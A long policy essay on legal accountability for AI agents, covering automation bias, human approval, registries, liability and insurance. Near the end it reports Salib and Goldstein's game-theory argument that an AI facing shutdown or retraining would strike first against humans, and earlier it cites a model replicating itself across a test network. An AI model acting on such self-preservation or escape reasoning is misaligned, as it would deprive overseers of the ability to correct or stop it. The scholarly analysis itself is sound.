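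Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. It found a similar pattern, with combinations beating humans alone by 0.53 but trailing the better partner by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical combination did about as well as the 36th percentile of the better partner's results. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had measured the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all of the searching and data extraction for the paper, with small checks by the researchers.

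These averages show that adding a person to a system doesn't always improve its performance, but they don't show whether human approval is worthwhile. A person who overrules an agent's good decisions will lower the average, but could still be useful by stopping a decision that would ruin the company. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where humans and AI divided a task, though they warn that this is a correlation.

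Recent experiments on automation bias are more encouraging than Green's review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. One group followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI generally improved pathologists' work, but in about 7% of cases it led them into an error they probably would not have made alone. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. It may have made them more serious, but there were too few errors to be sure.

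Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend a good deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did something close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This supports the requirement for competence, and also suggests that people who have no stake in an AI agent's actions and are paid for speed should not be the ones approving them.

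Showing people less can create a different problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to see all or only some of an AI model's predictions. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. Something similar could happen with an agent that asks for approval only occasionally, if its user assumes that anything it does without asking is safe.

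### Approving an agent's actions

A pathologist examines one case and usually has an opinion before consulting the AI, whereas an agent's user is trying to get something else done while permission requests keep arriving.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default for most subscribers with an automated check that lets most actions proceed but blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

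Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. That proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful user would have done the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. The company's experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

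The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, so having a human review every command would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than programmers whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than under the automated check (2.4%). This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

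Many users had already opted out of approving some or all of the agent's actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

The low refusal rate in the experiment can't be compared directly with the 4% to 9% in the studies of AI advice, because those rates may include cases in which the advice was correct. But the difference is large, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) offer a convincing explanation in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They add that long use of automation weakens the skills needed for supervision. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an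 irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as the machine does more of the work.

People seem to exercise more control at other points. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but they show that users were reading the plans. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers try to prevent an agent's mistakes by setting limits in advance and planning the work with it, and try to catch mistakes by monitoring the agent and reviewing its output. They had difficulty reviewing the agent's code, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

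Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise the agent instead of approving each step, and they may pay more attention in that role. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. Having a human help steer the agent is therefore worthwhile, even if having someone click "approve" 200 times a day is not.

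### The moral crumple zone

A person who clicks "approve" 200 times a day leaves a record of agreeing each time. If one of the approved actions causes a disaster, that record makes it easy to blame them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish writes more about public blame than legal liability, but thinks public blame can influence liability.

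One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that started the accident.

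Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. They had a little over four minutes to understand what was happening. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and the crew failed to recover from a stall that was simple to correct in principle. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

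Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish's account suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when they could see that something was wrong but were in a poor position to fix it.

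### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds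 before impact.

Uber had designed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. By then it was too late to avoid Herzberg, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. This left the emergency response to Vasquez, who looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the agency also said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed its recordings of them. The NTSB considers humans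 "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and notes that they get worse as the automation improves because failures become rarer.

Vasquez met several of the requirements for real control. She had the authority to brake, and the NTSB found no problem with her experience or knowledge of the system. But she had very little time and no warning from the car, which had been tracking an object in the road for more than four seconds.

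In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The company had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Only Vasquez faced charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was a matter of time. Her lawyers also maintained that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone.

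Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because, according to the NTSB, she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But the changes Uber made afterwards show how much control the company had. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software, none of which Vasquez could have done.

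A law requiring human approval could repeat this outcome if a signature let the company pass the blame to whoever signed. People paid to lend their names would be especially exposed. Legislators could avoid this by specifying that an employee's approval does not reduce the company's liability, and by making the company responsible for giving approvers enough time and information.

### A thousand actions an hour

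Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take one person eight hours and 20 minutes, so it would take nine people working without a break to keep up. If the law required human approval for only two of those actions, and each needed ten minutes, the review would take one person 20 minutes.

The eight hours might also achieve very little. Suppose one action in every 1,000 is dangerous, and tired reviewers catch 5% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests. They would spend about 167 hours reading to stop one dangerous action in every 20 hours of the agent's work.

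Two recent proposals for designing agents call for human review of high-stakes actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would also use review for irreversible actions and when the agent is unsure what its user wants, but warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) would have people preview or confirm high-impact actions. It says that actions involving payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders each need their own explicit rule.

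Asking for fewer approvals is not enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. A founder who sees two requests a month may still approve both in four seconds. To do better, the founder would need the full ten minutes and something to check the request against, such as a supplier's invoice or a bank statement that the agent did not write. Nobody appears to have tested whether people with that time and evidence catch most of the bad company registrations or loans that an agent might propose. The 39% rejection rate for plans is a hopeful sign, but it measures how often users disagreed with a plan, whether or not they had spotted a danger.

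Requiring human approval only for major acts also misses harm that builds up in small steps. The trading company could have run up its $2 million debt through 400 orders of $5,000 each, and a rule requiring approval for any order above $10,000 would have caught none of them. A limit on total unpaid orders would work better. With a $50,000 limit, the agent would have had to stop and ask after ten orders.

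### Speed and cost

At $60 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 actions would cost $500 for every hour the agent works, which would often be more than the work is worth. Reviewing two would cost $20. Cost is therefore a strong argument against requiring human approval for every action, but a weak one against requiring it for forming a company or taking out a large loan.

Much the same is true of speed. An agent that wants to register a company at midnight can wait for a person to approve it in the morning, and a delay of nine hours will rarely matter to a business that may last for years. Some important actions cannot wait, such as disconnecting a server during a cyberattack or selling an asset whose price is collapsing. A person can set limits on these actions beforehand and review them afterwards. This gives the person less control, so it matters more that somebody can reverse the action or pay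 for any harm it causes.

Competitive pressure is a harder problem. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check proposed about 25% more code changes. Those users may already have been unusually productive, but a manager who believes the figure has a reason to remove human approval wherever possible. A legal duty to keep an approval setting switched on would be difficult to enforce, because the deployer controls the setting and outsiders cannot see it. But if a registry or bank requires confirmation from a human before it acts, the deployer cannot switch that requirement off. This is another reason to reserve for human decision the acts that need an outside institution's cooperation.

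Approvers will still lose their skills if all they do is approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognise their own fatigue and give them ways to keep up their knowledge of the work. An officer who spent one day a month dealing directly with customers would be more likely to notice that the agent had invented customers. This takes more time than the 20 minutes of reviewing, but far less than having someone read everything.

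The law could also protect approvers who refuse, which the AI Act does not expressly do. It might require employers to record each refusal and its reasons, and forbid them to dismiss or penalise anyone for refusing in good faith. Registries and insurers could check whether approvers were paying attention by occasionally sending them a harmless test request that any careful person would reject, a method borrowed from Anthropic's experiment. Those who approved it would need more time or better information, or would need to be replaced.

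## How could every AI action be traced to an accountable human?

A record of human approval helps a victim only if the victim can find out whose agent was acting. In the trading company example, if the company's papers carry a false name, the creditors can sue the company for its $30,000 but cannot find the founders. To recover more, they would have to identify the agent, connect it to a named human and make that human pay. Several recent proposals deal with parts of this process, but a creditor gains little unless all three steps succeed.

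### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 article by law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Records show that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody admits to sending it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

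"Thin" identity links an action to a human principal, such as the member of the household or a stranger who set a trap for its agents. "Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another. It would settle whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and which of them made the decision.

Thin identity is enough for suing or prosecuting a person. The article's argument for thick identity starts with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only Walmart would be perverse, because the employee knew the plan and could have stopped without giving anything up. The owner of an AI agent may likewise have been careful and still had no idea what it would do. Taking resources away from the agent might change its behaviour, if the penalty falls on the right agent. This requires only that the agent pursues goals and needs resources to achieve them,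 not that it is conscious or afraid.

Thick identity is much harder to establish than thin identity because an agent doesn't have a single body as a human does. It can copy itself, run on several companies' models at once and have its parts replaced one by one.

### The algorithmic corporation

The article's solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have limited liability by default. The owners would have to disclose their identities when forming it, and a sale would take effect only once the public record showed the new owner. Delaware's AIC similarly separates an outside owner from an AI manager. The A-corp adds a quick way for strangers to check whether an agent acts for the company.

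The owner would give the managing agent a private key, which produces digital signatures that others cannot forge. The managing agent could then issue weaker credentials, called tokens, to other agents. In a candle shop, one agent's token might let it read suppliers' websites but spend nothing, while another's might let it spend up to $100. A national registry would hold the matching public keys and could list each agent's limits. A supplier's software would check every order against the registry and reject any that exceeded the agent's limit.

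Any act with a valid signature would count as the company's own, so the company could not argue that a junior agent had exceeded its instructions. The registry would also show who owned the company, which would provide thin identity for signed transactions. The technology already exists, since web browsers use similar certificates to check billions of connections a day.

Signatures are less useful when an agent can do harm without anyone's consent. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. That works for a purchase, but an agent breaking into a network has no reason to sign. When Anthropic's model published its malicious package, the organisations that installed it did not ask for the agent's credentials. Courts would need another rule to attribute such acts, or owners could escape liability for the worst things their agents did.

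Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's control of money and computing power. An agent holding the main key needs those resources to achieve anything, so it should share control only with agents that have the same goals. An agent told to book a flight to Istanbul, for example, would not give unlimited spending power to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen. A-corps that shared control carelessly would lose their money and disappear. The survivors would behave like single agents with something to lose. Courts could therefore influence them through fines and damages.

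This is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. Competition removes companies that lose money, so one that breaks the law profitably without getting caught can survive. An A-corp also has little to lose if its owner withdraws the profits every month. The article acknowledges that an owner might take out all the assets and close the company, but predicts that some owners will leave money in a successful one. The case for thin identity does not depend on any of this, so a government could adopt the registry even if it doubted the theory about agents' incentives.

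If the trading company had been an A-corp with a truthful registration, its creditors would have had the founders' names within minutes. They would still have received only $30,000 unless a court found a reason to set aside limited liability.

### Registries and licence plates

Hadfield proposed a simpler registry in 2024. An AI agent that transacts online would need a registered identity, and anyone dealing with it would have to verify that identity, as employers verify that a new worker is allowed to work. A person or business would be legally responsible for each agent and would be named in every transaction. A state could also require a local representative who can receive lawsuits, as states usually do for companies from elsewhere.

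Hadfield thinks the law can solve the problem of copies by drawing artificial boundaries, as it does when it requires each business to have a unique name. Hadfield also thinks people may eventually need to be able to sue agents, which would need enough assets to pay damages. This idea is close to the A-corp, except that Hadfield would give legal status to the agent and *How to Count AIs* would give it to a company that agents run.

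According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre propose that a national registry issue each AI agent an ID that, like a car's licence plate, leads to a human supervisor. But the supervisor often doesn't own the company using the agent. The supervisor may be better placed to stop the agent, while the owner gets the profits. The registry should record both people, because if the ID led only to the supervisor, an employee earning $50,000 a year might become the easiest person to blame for a $2 million loss.

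Such registries depend on suppliers, websites and banks refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, to deny banking services to AI-run companies that have no responsible human. This would partly solve the problem of permissive jurisdictions. The Marshall Islands could still register such companies, but a French or American bank would refuse them accounts.

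The existing standards would need revising. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, points out that rules requiring banks to know their customers assume a human account holder. If an agent controls the account, the customer might be its deployer, the company that built the model or the developer of the software connecting the two. Criminals could use this confusion to pass money through a chain of agents until nobody can see who owns it. Even after the standards are revised, many jurisdictions may be slow to comply. FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, and in 2025 it reported that only 40 of 138 jurisdictions were largely compliant.

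The EU already has a small registry. Once the AI Act's registration duties apply, providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act must register themselves and their systems in a database before putting them on the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the database records that a system exists but does not control its conduct, and that it probably leaves out most agents.

### Checking authority before each act

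*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, describes a more ambitious system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would link every AI agent to an identified legal person. That person would write the agent's limits into a contract or policy that software can read. A program outside the agent's control would compare each important act with those limits and allow it, block it or refer it to a human.

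Such a program could have enforced a limit on the trading company's total unpaid orders. If the supplier had also used AULA, its own software would have checked the agent's authority, so the supplier would not have had to trust the company's account of it.

AULA would give each copy of an agent its own entry beneath the agent that made it. A copy could never have more authority than the original, and cancelling the original's authority would also cancel the copies' authority. An agent without an owner could not register. If an agent's owner disappeared, its credential would eventually expire and registered businesses would stop dealing with it. This is a better way to handle abandoned agents than waiting for somebody to claim them.

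There seems to be some demand for a common standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October report in *American Banker* that banks had begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, said banks had no agreed way to verify an agent or know what the customer had authorised.

AULA is still mostly a design. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are under way on a supercomputer, but the November paper has no results from them. The paper also acknowledges that badly written limits could do more harm than good, and that the system would record a careless approval without preventing it. Contracts between registered businesses may not help an injured person who isn't a party to them. The legal person behind an agent can also be a company. If that company has only $30,000, even a perfect record won't let creditors recover more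 than that from it, so the registry would also have to record the people who own and control the company.

### Who pays for an error nobody could foresee?

Knowing whose agent caused the harm does not settle who must pay. On 16 November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Establishing that OpenAI was responsible for running the agents is the easier part of that case. The harder part is deciding what the company should have done, since California alleges that it tested very capable models without adequate safeguards.

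Suppose a shopkeeper uses a well-tested agent exactly as its developer recommends. The agent misreads an unusual label and tells a customer that a garden heater is safe indoors, and the customer's $500,000 house burns down. Neither the shopkeeper nor the developer could reasonably have foreseen the mistake. Under ordinary negligence law, the customer's family would lose because nobody was careless. California's AB 316 would not change this, because it still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

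In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose applying objective standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI. A court would ask whether they had reduced risks reasonably, or presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an act, so it would not have to find an intention in the software. Delaware's draft already uses a similar presumption against the AIC. This approach would help the supplier whom an agent defrauded, but it would not help the family if the standard were reasonable care and everyone had met it.

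*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to find human fault in the design of an AI system. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for care. A court would map how developers, fine-tuners (firms that retrain a model for a particular use), deployers and users had each shaped what happened, and divide the blame among them. Most of it might fall on the developer if it had trained the agent to close sales without checking safety claims, or on the shopkeeper if they had switched such a check off.

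This could show that some errors that looked unforeseeable were foreseeable, but it cannot establish fault when nobody was at fault. It might also be expensive. A customer who has lost a $500 deposit cannot afford an expert to examine a model's training, though a family with a $500,000 claim may be able to.

Mukherjee and Chang also describe a Roman rule on the debts of enslaved people whose masters let them run businesses. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, while one who had only provided a fund to trade with owed no more than the fund's value. Under this rule, the trading company's founders would be liable for $2 million if they had ordered the false delivery dates, but only for what was in the company if they had merely left the agent running. Modern company law reaches much the same result.

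A legislature could instead make firms liable for AI agents as they are for employees. That liability currently requires the employee to have committed a wrong, so a statute would have to treat an agent's act as a wrong if the same act by a human in that job would be one. In the heater case, the shop would pay if a competent shop assistant would have read the label correctly, even though the shopkeeper was blameless. If a competent assistant would have made the same mistake, the family would bear the loss.

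Employers can escape this liability when an employee does something unconnected with the job, and *How to Count AIs* cites a California case in which a hospital did not have to pay for an employee's sexual assault. A firm might argue that its candle-buying agent was no longer doing its job when it broke into a supplier's computers. But an agent has no private life, so a statute could treat everything it does while the firm is running it as part of the job.

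Strict liability is simpler because the family would have to prove only that the agent caused the fire, and whoever the statute named would pay. *How to Count AIs* objects that making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented does not deter anything and may seem unfair. But a shopkeeper who has to pay for every error can use the agent less, for example by leaving questions about heater safety to a human. The family also needs money to replace its house, whether or not the payment improves anyone's behaviour.

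| Rule | What the family must prove | Who bears the loss if nobody could have foreseen the error |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone was careless | The family |
| Objective standards | Someone failed to meet a standard such as reasonable care | The family, if everyone met the standard |
| Operational agency | The system's design and records reveal someone's fault | The family, if they reveal none |
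| Liability as for an employee | A human who did the same in that job would have been at fault | The shop, if so; otherwise the family |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | The shop or the developer, as far as it can pay |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The agent caused the harm | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |

### Compulsory insurance

Liability insurance, often proposed as an alternative to these rules, pays only when the insured person is liable. If negligence remained the test for liability, the shop's insurer could refuse to pay for the heater because the shopkeeper had not been careless. Compulsory insurance would therefore protect victims of unforeseeable errors only if the law also imposed strict liability or required the insurer to pay regardless of fault.

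Britain took the second approach for self-driving cars in 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the family would not have to find out whether the shop, the developer or a software supplier was responsible. But there is little experience of the British rule so far.

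Insurance could be cheap for ordinary businesses. Suppose a shop's AI agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $500,000 fire. Insurance would then cost the shop $50 a year, plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit. Shops whose agents could only sell candles would pay less, and those selling chemicals would pay much more or have to add safeguards.

These figures leave out the shared defects that worry Zucca, and insurers are already wary. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies. A legislature that made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it would in effect ban many agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if deployers could not manage and insure the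 risk.

*Law at the Speed of AI* summarises Kevin Werbach's proposal for registering AI agents, which would begin with incentives. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. A higher tier would record its function and responsible deployer in return for some legal protection. The highest tier would add a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside for claims. A bond is easier to arrange than insurance against every possible harm, but a $50,000 bond would cover only a tenth of the family's house.

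### What company registers show

Governments have already tried to trace companies to the people behind them, with mixed results. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small American companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. FinCEN expected the requirement to cover more than 30 million existing companies and estimated that a company with a simple ownership structure would spend about $85 on its first report.

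Since March 2025, when companies formed in the United States became exempt, the reporting duty has covered only certain companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state. If the trading company's founders formed it in Wyoming through a website, they would not have to report, even if all three lived abroad. The Treasury described the change as relief for small businesses. An agent registry would impose a similar small burden on millions of users who had done nothing wrong, so it could meet the same opposition. The exemption also shows that a government can abandon most of a register without the legislature repealing the law behind it.

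Britain has kept and tightened its register. Since 2016, companies have had to name the people with significant control over them, and anyone can read the entries for free. But for years the registry, Companies House, accepted most of what companies filed. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2018 that about 4,000 of the people listed as controlling companies were under two years old.

Since November 2025, new company directors in Britain have had to verify their identity, for example by matching a passport to their face, and existing directors have had to do so over the following year. This should make it much harder to use an invented name like the one on the trading company's papers. It is too early to tell how much fraud the check will prevent, and it establishes only that a director is a real person.

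### People paid to be the named human

Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Identity checks help a little. Britain gives each verified person a personal code, which makes it easier to see that one person holds 4,000 directorships. A registry could use such codes to enforce a limit like India's cap of 20 directorships. Someone who wanted to run 4,000 companies would then need 200 nominees instead of one, and each would be another potential witness.

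The law can also pursue whoever gives a nominee instructions. Under British law, a person whose instructions the directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and has many of a director's duties. This would help if the three founders hired a stranger to sign for them, but not if the stranger were following the agent's instructions, because the agent is not a person. The stranger would then be the only human with a director's duties, and might have no savings to cover damages.

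For this reason a registry should not rely on the nominee's own money. It could require insurance or a bond before activating an agent's credential, so that some money would be available whoever had signed. An insurer would also have a reason to ask whether the named human understood the business, because it would lose money if the human did not.

### Agents that never register

Criminals will not register their agents voluntarily, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. *How to Count AIs* therefore proposes penalising both sides, perhaps by making a business that failed to check an agent's credentials share liability for any harm the agent causes. That could work for a bank or a large website, but a seller of stolen data would ignore it.

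Some agents may also spread without anyone's permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a study that Anthropic published in October 2026, in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result does not show that the model could defeat good security. But copies like these would not appear in any registry. AULA's businesses could refuse to trade with them but could not stop them from running on machines the copies had already taken over.

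A more ordinary problem is that an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person. *How to Count AIs* says that humans would face no new identity checks when they shop for themselves. But if a website cannot tell agents from humans, agents can avoid registration by using the page meant for humans. The website would then have to ask every visitor to prove they are human, or accept that some agents will get through.

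Car registration is a useful comparison because it is compulsory and familiar but still incomplete. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that about one in seven American drivers had no insurance in 2022. Britain compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers must fund. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the trading company's customers even if nobody found the founders. Honest users would pay for it, and the fund would need to limit claims to stop people inventing losses.

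### Privacy and cost to small users

A register that lets any supplier identify an agent's owner could also let a stalker find out which agents somebody uses and what they buy. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that giving the general public access to registers of companies' owners interfered too much with privacy. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still ask for access, but this takes longer than a public search.

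AULA's public record would not contain names. *How to Count AIs* compares its system to a payment card, because a shop can check that the card is valid but only the bank knows more about the customer. The comparison does not fit well with the article's plan for public records of who owns each A-corp. A sensible compromise would be to show the public that an agent is registered and insured, give its owner's name to anyone with a plausible legal claim, and let police obtain the rest with a court order. Claimants must be able to get the name quickly and cheaply, or the register will be of little use for small claims.

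Cost matters most for people whose agents do little. If everyone with an AI agent had to own a company and pay the $1,000 annual tax in Delaware's draft, someone whose agent bought $3,000 of groceries a year would pay a third more. *How to Count AIs* suggests a lighter version covering only high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare. Another option is for the provider of a shopping assistant to register once, insure all its users and keep their details, as a card company does. Users would need to register separately only if their agent started trading as a business, borrowing money or running on their own copy of a model.

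This would spare most households, but much would depend on how the law defined a business. The trading company's agent could have made its first few purchases under any exemption meant for shoppers. A limit based on unpaid orders and customers' deposits would apply to the company earlier than one based on annual revenue, because the company had taken on large debts before it had much revenue.

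## Would giving AI systems some legal rights make people safer?

Registries, insurance and human approval would all leave an AI agent owning nothing. Some scholars think this is dangerous because an AI system that can do serious harm will be safer to live alongside if it has something to lose. They argue that the law should let some future systems own property, make contracts and sue. Supporters of human control would let only people and the companies they run own property, so a legislature could not satisfy both groups.

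### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Both also worked on the proposal for algorithmic corporations. They write about systems that would outperform people at most valuable work and pursue long-term goals, some of which people would not share. Their argument depends only on how the systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

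Under current law, an AI system with its own goals would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped with the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer would have a strong reason to delete or retrain it. The police and courts would take the developer's side. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to act first, against governments as well as the developer.

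Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. Shutting a system down or retraining it counts as a human attack. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

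Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that expects to be deleted however it behaves has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help on its own, but not reliably. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them, but had to treat them well enough that obedient AIs got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AIs would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. This works only because the total is 5,000. If it were 3,999, no split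 could give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because they would lose whatever the AIs gained from it.

### How trade could change the game

A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged it or its property, since otherwise people could threaten it to get better terms.

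In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack happens only once, and trades can continue for years. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Once AI systems have rights, each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but attacking is still best if it expects an attack. Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help by showing that humans intend to trade.

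Their evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but neither group could copy itself or learn to do without the other. Trade does not always prevent war between people either. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

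### Assumptions that decide the result

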